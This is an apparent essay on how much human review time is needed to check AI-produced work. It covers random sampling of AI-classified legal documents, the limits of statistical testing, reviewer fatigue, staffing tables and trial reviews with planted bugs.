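Reading a sample is much cheaper than reading everything, but it answers a different question. Suppose an AI system has marked 10,000 documents as irrelevant, and a lawyer reads 299 of them at random without finding a mistake. If 1% of the documents were wrongly marked, the chance of this would be

0.99^299 ≈ 5%

The lawyer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. At 25 documents per hour, reviewing the sample takes 12 hours, compared with 400 for the whole set.

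This assumes the lawyer recognises every mistake. If they notice half, the same clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need a clean sample of 598 documents, which would take about 24 hours to read.

A rate below 1% still allows for almost 100 wrongly marked documents, and the sample can't show which ones. An e-mail that could decide the case would have only a 3% chance of being among the 299 sampled. Sampling is therefore useful for judging whether the system's work is acceptable overall, but it would probably miss a rare and serious mistake.

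Programs are also harder to sample than sets of documents. A reader can pick functions at random, but some defects appear only when two functions work together. Sampling helps even less with a proof, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

Testing can't practically confirm very low error rates. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a billion trials, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software that lives depend on. They also reject the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, which people had used to justify combining several versions for safety.

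### From hours to people

People can't review carefully for eight hours a day. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, inspection exhausts people after an hour or two, and most of the recommendations that Boodoo and colleagues collected limit meetings to two hours. These limits come largely from experience, and it is uncertain exactly when people start missing more errors.

Fagan considers two such sessions a day acceptable, which comes to 20 hours a week. Freelance editors bill 20 to 25 hours a week, though they also have administrative work. Twenty hours is therefore a sensible starting point for staffing.

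| Review | Hours | Weeks for one person at 20 hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program, reader who knows the system | 50 | 2.5 |
| Program, reader new to the system | 147 | 7.4 |
| Program, IBM's team of four | 590 | 29.5, or 7.4 for the team |
| Report, copyediting only | 50–80 | 2.5–4 |
| Legal documents | 200–500 | 10–25 |
| Mathematics paper | 8–50 | 0.4–2.5 |

Document reviewers often work longer days than this, so a law firm might finish sooner. But nobody seems to have measured whether their recall falls in the sixth or seventh hour.

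Splitting a review among several people finishes it sooner but takes more total hours, because each person has to learn the background. Suppose the 50-hour review has to be finished in a week, and each reviewer can spend 20 hours on it. If each needs five of those hours to learn how the program works, three reviewers have only 45 hours left for the review, so the planner needs a fourth. Each reviewer also sees only part of the program, so someone has to check how the parts fit together.

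The planner also needs to know how often work arrives. If an AI system produces a new 10,000-line program every week and each takes 147 hours to review, the company needs more than seven full-time reviewers. If each reviewer is away six weeks a year for holidays and other absences, the company needs nine.

### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much they change the answer. The ranges come from different artifacts, so the order is approximate.

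| Input | Range | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of checking | Copyediting or fact-checking a 100,000-word report | 10 to 16 times |
| Time each person spends on code | 20 or 147 hours for 10,000 lines | 7 times |
| Yield of one reader, if the target is 95% | 70% or 19% | 3 or 15 readers |
| Cost of a missed defect | 16 or 160 hours | 3 times |
| Defects per thousand lines | 7.5 or 40 | 2.3 times |
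| Lines that need review | 6,000 or 10,000 | 1.7 times |
| Review hours per week | 20 or 25 | 1.25 times, for the number of people only |

The planner should therefore decide what kind of checking they need before refining the other numbers. Counting the lines precisely makes little difference when the time per line could be wrong by a factor of seven.

The range for yield comes from published code inspections that Briand and colleagues collected. Some of those yields are for whole teams, so an individual reader's yield could be below 19%. The number of readers is based on the assumption that readers miss errors independently of one another.

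A team can narrow these ranges by recording its own reviews. McCann calculates that each hour spent collecting and analysing inspection data saves about 20 hours of testing and fixing. But that figure compares a team preparing at 300 lines per hour with one preparing at the ideal speed, so the saving comes from slowing down, which a team could do without keeping records. Still, records take little effort to keep, and the team could use them to see how its own yield changes with speed.

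A short trial before a large review would also help. A colleague could plant ten realistic bugs in 400 lines of code and ask two people to review it separately. At 100 lines per hour, the reading would take 8 person-hours. The trial would give a usable estimate of speed but only a rough one of yield. If a reader finds five of the ten bugs, their true yield could be from about 19% to 81%. Finding 20 out of 40 would narrow that range to between 34% and 66%.
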